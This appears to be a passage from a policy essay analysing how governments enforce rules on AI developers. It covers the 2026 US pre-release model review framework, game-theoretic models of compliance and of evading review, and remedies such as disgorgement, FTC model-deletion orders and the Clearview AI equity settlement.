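The US system began in June with Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The government has not published the system's rules. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

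Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without authority from an existing or new statute. But on 12 June the government showed that it could remove a model without a licensing law, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had to withdraw the model from Americans too because it couldn't easily check the nationality of a public chatbot's users. The models returned on 1 July.

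OpenAI faced pressure next, and on 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Timothy B. Lee took the restricted release as a sign that Anthropic had not been singled out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval.

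Withdrawal is a powerful sanction because it immediately stops the revenue from a product. A model that earns $1.4 million a day would lose about $26 million in 19 days, which is 26 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, and nobody would have to win a lawsuit first. But a sanction deters a violation only if a firm can avoid it by complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary and suggests that it had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model. If the government withdraws compliant and non-compliant products equally often, the threat of withdrawal gives developers no extra reason to comply.

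The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of how little they had revealed about their tests. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

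### Would the reviewers have noticed?

The executive order is mainly about cybersecurity, and the 30-day window is aimed at the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reviewers looking for those skills would probably have missed all three earlier violations.

| Case | Would a cybersecurity test have found it? | What would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Probably not | A few requests for famous characters, and a look at the opt-out policy |
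| Grok | Probably not | A few requests to undress a consenting tester's photograph |
| Pirated books | No | Records of where the training data came from |

Grok's problem would have been the easiest to detect with the right test. If Grok really complied with 90 per cent of requests to undress someone, two test requests would have had about a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. But xAI caused the flood of images by adding an editing tool to X, and a system that reviews only new frontier models might never have examined that tool.

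Reviewers would easily have seen the copyrighted characters in Sora's videos but might not have known what to do about them. An official who blocked the app would have been deciding a fair-use question that judges had not yet answered. Review is much better suited to enforcing clear rules, such as the ban on sexualised images of children.

The use of pirated books would have been the hardest breach for reviewers to detect. They can't reliably tell from a model's answers whether its developer bought a book or downloaded it from LibGen, so they would have needed purchase records and internal messages. The downloads also happened before release, so a review could only have kept the companies from benefiting from the breach.

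GPT-5.6 shows how narrow a security review can be. The government limited who could first use the model, but nothing in the executive order suggests that reviewers would have checked for the risk assessments involved in the Midas Project's disputed allegation.

### Review in the launch game

Suppose review costs each of the two developers $3 million and reviewers catch every violation. Neither developer can launch with the forbidden feature, so each earns $97 million. If both violated instead, each would earn $75 million at an expected sanction S of $20 million, or $95 million at an S of zero. Both should therefore welcome review, provided it also binds their rival. But if mutual violation earned each of them $105 million before sanctions, because outsiders bore the harm, they would prefer it to review whenever S was below $8 million.

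The agreement breaks down if a developer can avoid review, for example by launching abroad, or by passing review with a harmless product and adding the forbidden feature in an unreviewed update. A developer that avoids review gets the violator's payoff without the deduction of 3 for review, while the only developer to submit earns 70 − 3 = 67.

| | B submits | B escapes |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits** | A 97, B 97 | A 67, B 140 − S |
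| **A escapes** | A 140 − S, B 67 | A 95 − S, B 95 − S |

A does better to escape when S is below 43 if B submits, or below 28 if B escapes. Without review these thresholds were 40 and 25, so a review that firms can avoid makes violations slightly more likely. At an S of 41, for instance, both developers would comply if there were no review, but one escapes when there is. If the home authority can't punish a launch abroad at all, S is zero and both escape.

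A developer may want to launch abroad before review at home even if the foreign market is small. Suppose doing so brings a head start worth 10, a quarter of the usual value, and carries no sanction. If its rival submits to review, the developer earns 107 after paying for review at home, compared with 97 if it waits. Governments could remove this advantage by recognising one another's reviews, or by closing the home market to developers that have launched elsewhere without review. Export controls may let Washington restrict what American companies offer abroad, but they don't stop a foreign rival from launching there.

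Reviewing every update would close the other gap, but ten reviews a year at 3 each would cost each developer 30 and leave it with 70, less than the 75 each earned when both violated at an S of 20. Reviewing only updates that add a listed risk, such as editing photographs of real people, would cost less and let developers fix ordinary bugs without review.

Skipping review is also easy to prove. A court may need years to decide whether a video infringes copyright, but an authority knows at once whether a developer submitted its product. Suppose a developer that skips review has a 95 per cent chance of paying a fine one year later. At a discount rate of 30 per cent, a fine of about 59 is enough to raise S to 43. If the chance of payment were 50 per cent and payment took three years, the fine would have to be about 189. A fine for failing to submit can therefore deter more than a larger fine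 for an offence that is harder to prove, although checking for a submission won't catch a developer that submits one product and releases another.

### Capture, incumbents and delay

Reviewers may become too close to the companies they supervise. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 government audit of aircraft certification, which found that one manufacturer had approved 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX took only 394 days from first flight to certification, and two of the aircraft later crashed. AI reviewers could also become too close to developers if no one else had the experts and computers needed to test a model. Paying outside testers from a common fund would help. So would ensuring that approval doesn't block lawsuits, because injured people could then go to court even if the reviewer had favoured the developer.

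Review can also give the government influence over developers. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, including limits on a model's outputs. The secrecy of the current framework makes this worry hard to dismiss. A statute could limit reviewers to a published list of tests, require written reasons for a refusal and allow a quick appeal. Transformer notes that even Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so one can object to how Washington used its power in June without rejecting review altogether.

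Review can also protect established companies from competition. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the big developers have read the unpublished rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A fixed review cost of 3 would take 3 per cent of the profit of a company earning 100, but 30 per cent of the profit of one earning 10. Publishing the rules would remove the unfair advantage in information, and the government could pay for small firms' reviews. Exempting small firms from review would be riskier, because fines are least effective at deterring firms with few assets.

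The most common complaint is that review is slow. RANE warns that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The game's review cost of 3 may well be too low. If a new model would earn $1.4 million a day, a 30-day wait could cost about $41 million, roughly the value of the whole head start. At that rate, with an S of 20, the developers would prefer review to mutual violation only if review took less than about 18 days.

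But a company doesn't have to lose the full 30 days, because it can give reviewers a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests. A strict deadline would also help. If the reviewers hadn't objected by then, the developer could launch, and the authority would have to justify any further delay. A deadline would suit a check for nude images of real people, which might take an afternoon, better than a search for dangerous abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure.

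## Taking away the gain: disgorgement, model deletion and equity for victims

A reviewer may miss a breach, or a developer may add a forbidden feature after the review. By the time a court hears the case, the developer already has the users, the revenue or the trained model. The court can order the developer to pay for the harm it caused, or order *disgorgement*, which means giving up what it gained from the violation.

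### Harm or gain

The gain from breaking a rule and the harm it causes can differ greatly. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, describe a person who saves $1,000 by skipping a precaution and causes $10,000 of harm. If courts always measured correctly, having to pay either amount would deter the person, who would gain nothing by skipping the precaution.

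But courts make mistakes, and even a small underestimate of the gain can stop liability based on gain from deterring people. Suppose skipping a precaution saves someone $1,000 and causes $10,000 of harm. If the court puts the gain at $950, the person keeps $50 and will skip the precaution, and the same would be true if the harm were $2,000 or $200,000. If liability is based on harm, the court would have to underestimate the harm by more than 90 per cent before skipping the precaution became profitable.

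Polinsky and Shavell give an example of a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If courts can be wrong by up to $1 about either, social welfare falls 32 per cent below its best level under gain-based liability, but less than 1 per cent under harm-based liability. The loss under gain-based liability is so large because about a third of the court's estimates of the gain are a dollar too low, and anyone who expects that error goes ahead with the harmful act. Even if the court can be wrong by $25 about the harm and only $1 about the gain, the loss is 35 per cent under gain-based liability and 4 per cent under harm-based liability.

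This favours making developers pay for harm when a court can value it roughly, for example by asking what a studio would have charged to license a character. It is less helpful for Grok, because the example assumes that everyone a court would find careless has to pay, and many of the women in Grok's images will never sue. Humiliation also has no market price. If total damages were therefore smaller than xAI's gain, an order to give up the gain would at least set a minimum for what xAI pays. A court unsure of the gain should probably guess high, because an overestimate still deters conduct that does more harm than good, which an underestimate would let through.

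### Taking back 40

In the launch game, a developer that violates alone gains 40 and its rival loses 30. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a court makes the violator hand back the 40, the violator still expects to gain 20. To remove the incentive, the court has to take the gain multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that the violator has to pay, which here is twice the gain, or 80.

| Order, with a 50% chance of payment | Violator's expected cost | Violator's remaining gain | Rival's expected loss |
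|---|---|---|---|
| Hand back 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Pay 80 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Pay 80, of which 30 goes to the rival | 40 | 0 | 15 |

Delay raises the multiple further, to 4.4 if payment comes after three years and the firm discounts at 30 per cent. Adding interest fully offsets the effect of delay only if the interest rate matches the firm's discount rate. At 5 per cent interest, an order to hand back 40 has an expected cost at launch of 10.5, compared with 9.1 without interest.

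Compensating the rival can also improve the violator's incentives. If the violator is certain to pay for both its rival's loss of 30 and the harm to everyone else, violating becomes unprofitable once the harm to everyone else exceeds 10. Above that same threshold, the violation is a net loss to society in the launch game.

Disgorgement is harder to apply when both developers violate. Each then earns 95, less than the 100 each would have earned if both had complied, so a court that compares these two figures will find no gain to take. If the court uses that comparison, both developers will violate even if it catches every violation, because a developer that complied alone would earn only 70. The court should instead compare each developer's 95 with the 70 it would have earned by complying while its rival violated, which gives a gain of 25. The choice of comparison could matter in cases over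 pirated books, which several developers used.

### Destroying the model

When the gain is a trained model, an authority can order the developer to destroy it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, first used this remedy in 2019, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" built with it, as Mintz (2024) reports.

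Earlier orders had often let companies keep what they had built. JOLT Digest reports that another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, contrasted the 2021 settlement between the FTC and Everalbum, a photo-app company, with earlier cases against Google and Facebook, which were fined $170 million and $5 billion but did not have to give up their algorithms.

According to the FTC, Everalbum automatically switched on face recognition for most users of its Ever app and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, which includes their photographs. The FTC later reached similar settlements with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over its Kurbo app for children, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

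| | Everalbum (2021) | WW/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to destroy | Photographs from closed accounts, facial data used without consent, and models built from users' biometric information | Children's data collected without parental consent, and models built from it | Images from its facial-recognition system, and algorithms built from them |
| Deadline | 30 days for photographs, 90 for models | 90 days for models | 45 days for photographs and videos |
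| Proof of deletion | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Written confirmation |
| Other penalty | No fine | $1.5 million | Five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance |

Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify third parties that had received the images and tell them to delete their copies, according to The HIPAA Journal.

The FTC relied mainly on the companies' word. Its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum treated a false statement as perjury. It also let officials demand records within ten days, interview willing staff and pose as customers. Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to list what it kept and delete it later. The order did not require an independent expert to confirm that the models were gone. An official posing as a customer could find out whether face recognition was still on sale, but not whether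 the company had retrained the model behind it.

How much a developer loses from a deletion order depends on how hard the model is to replace, which may have little to do with how much the developer gained from the violation. LexBlog suggested that a large company could rebuild such models within days or weeks, in which case deletion takes away very little. But a developer that had spent $300 million on computing for one model could lose that entire investment because a small part of the training data was unlawful. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, even a few photographs could be enough to require deletion.

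Deletion also takes only future gains. The impatient firm's head start in the launch game was worth 40 at launch, but half of that value came in the first year. An order that destroys the model after one year therefore removes the remaining 20, and an order after three years removes only 5.

It is uncertain whether a court would order the remedy. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not have ordered. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, but a developer with a $300 million model would have a much stronger reason to litigate.

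Model deletion makes most sense when the breach lies in how a company built the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticises its spread to cases where the harm comes from how a company uses the model, and concludes that it is often inappropriate. For example, a court could order xAI to stop Grok from undressing real people in images without making it delete the whole model. Deletion better suits cases involving pirated books, but Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy only the pirated files, not its models.

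### The FTC's retreat

The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. The agency had just settled with the dating service OkCupid over its handling of users' data without requiring deletion, and a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require it either. Hughes and Whitford contrast these settlements with the common use of deletion under the previous chair, Lina Khan, though two cases don't prove that the agency has abandoned the remedy. The FTC also voted 2–0 to set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*.

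The OkCupid case also shows how late deletion can come. In 2014 the company gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a facial-recognition developer whose investors included OkCupid's founders. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 12 years after receiving the photographs, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. OkCupid paid nothing, because the agency has no power to fine companies for this type of violation, and the settlement did not order deletion, so it took away none of the gain.

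### A stake in Clearview

A start-up may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes but still have valuable prospects. Clearview AI was in this position. It had copied billions of photographs from public websites to build a search engine for faces, and people whose faces were in the database sued. An Illinois law on biometric data allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a tenth of Illinois's roughly 12 million residents had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1.2 billion, more than five times its estimated value of $225 million.

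In March 2025, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois approved a settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* that would pay victims the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company, then about $52 million, if Clearview listed on the stock market, merged or was sold. A retired judge, acting for the victims as settlement master, could instead sell the right to the stake or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the approval. He would have to make that demand by 30 September 2027.

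Lawyers would take 39.1 per cent, leaving about $31 million. The claims administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so the average payment would be roughly $250 to $480. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

An equity stake addresses two weaknesses of an ordinary fine. It can be worth more than the money a company has today, which helps with the firms that Shavell described as unable to pay. Its value also grows with the company, so delay doesn't necessarily reduce it. But the victims bear the risk that the company fails or is never sold.

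But 23 per cent is a weak deterrent when the violation created most of the company's value. A founder certain to lose that share would still gain from any violation that raised the company's value by more than 30 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of losing it, the violation would only need to raise the value by about 13 per cent. Clearview's whole product depended on the photographs, so taking back the full gain might have meant taking nearly the whole company. The mediator worried that too large a stake would scare off the investors Clearview needed to survive.

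The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal before Coleman approved it. They said it had "severe flaws" and did not meaningfully redress the harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). They objected that nobody knew what the company was worth or whether the victims would be paid, and that the lawyers' share was too high. They also doubted that the stake would "redirect the company's moral compass".

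On appeal, 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states called the deal inherently unfair because it did not stop Clearview from using the victims' faces. They said the deal should at least let people across the country opt out. One objecting victim told Coleman that she wanted the bad behaviour to stop, not a tiny fraction of the profits from it.

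This last objection is valid, because victims who own shares in the company benefit when it sells more of the product they sued over. A cash award doesn't give them that interest. If the company has only one product, an order to stop selling it may leave the company unable to pay them.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval of the settlement in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), but on narrower grounds than the states had urged. Every representative who had accepted the deal belonged to one of the better-paid state groups, so nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get one share. All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them.

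The judges did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in Clearview, or to leaving out a ban. They noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. They also called the nationwide claim for *unjust enrichment*, a common legal basis for disgorgement, speculative. The parties now have to negotiate again. Another company could also offer victims a stake, but this remedy has not yet been shown to work for Clearview's victims.

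### Gains that are hard to find or recover

Disgorgement is simplest when the forbidden feature is the whole product, but usually the feature is one of many. Grok's downloads, for example, rose for several possible reasons. A court could compare countries that blocked the feature with similar countries that did not, or check how many new users ever tried it. Both methods would leave a wide margin of error, and if the court's estimate were too low, the developer would keep some of the gain.

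The court can reduce that danger by making the violator prove which profits were innocent. Similarly, under American copyright law, the owner only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer then has to prove its costs and the share of profit that came from other sources. If xAI couldn't separate its lawful subscribers from the rest, it would have to hand over the profit from all of them. But this rule is little use against an app like Sora that loses money, because the gain may consist of publicity or a higher valuation, which an order to hand over profits can't reach. A stake in the company can capture the higher valuation.

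A court would find it difficult to take away the users a developer gained through a rule-breaking feature. Many may stay after the developer withdraws the feature, so a court that counted revenue only up to the withdrawal could miss most of the gain. To include later revenue, it would have to estimate how long those users would stay and how many would have joined anyway.

Knowledge, such as what Anthropic learned from its pirated library, is even harder to take away. A developer might also train a new model on the output of the one it has to destroy. The Everalbum order covered models made in whole or in part with the biometric information, but it did not specify whether this included models trained on another model's output. A future order could explicitly cover such models, though a court might have to trace them through several generations of products.

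Deletion can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. A hospital that had built its record system on a model would have to replace it, which might cost more than the developer gained. Giving customers six months to switch would reduce the damage but let the developer keep earning money from the model. The court could let the service continue and take the revenue from those months, provided that keeping the model running did not cause further harm.

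### Making the violator wait

A court could instead cancel the head start by keeping the violator out of the market for as long as the violation put it ahead. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, already allows something close to this. Even after a secret becomes public, a court can extend a ban on using it for long enough to remove the commercial advantage the thief gained.

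Suppose a developer launched three months early, and each month off the market costs it as much as each month's lead earned. A certain and immediate ban would have to last three months to cancel the gain. If the chance of a ban were only 50 per cent, the ban would have to last six months. If it also came three years late, and the annual discount rate were 30 per cent, it would have to last about 13 months. A shorter ban would be enough if the company had grown in the meantime, because each month off the market would then cost it more.

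One advantage of a ban over a fine is that the violator's customers may go to the rival that complied. This could restore some of the rival's loss of 30 without a court having to measure it. But if several developers broke the rule and only one has to stop, the customers may move to another violator.

Rite Aid's five-year ban is a useful precedent for enforcement, but it took away a security tool and left the chain's main business alone. Clearview's separate 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union went further by restricting the company's product. It permanently barred Clearview from giving private companies access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and barred it from serving Illinois government agencies for five years. However, nobody had calculated these limits to match a lead over a rival.

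An early temporary order would be more effective than a long ban years later. In the lawsuit that led to the proposed stake, the plaintiffs asked for such an order in April 2021, and within two months Clearview agreed to stop distributing Illinois residents' biometric data. But by then the first federal suit was more than a year old. Early orders are also more likely to stop a lawful product, so they are better suited to enforcing clear rules than unsettled ones.

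The court could also bar the developer from accepting new users while existing customers kept their service. This would protect the hospital and stop the developer from adding to its lead, provided the harmful feature had been removed. But the developer could still train its next model and return with a better product. If the advantage came from unlawful data, the court would have to delay that training too, and checking what a company is training is much harder than checking whether its app accepts new users.
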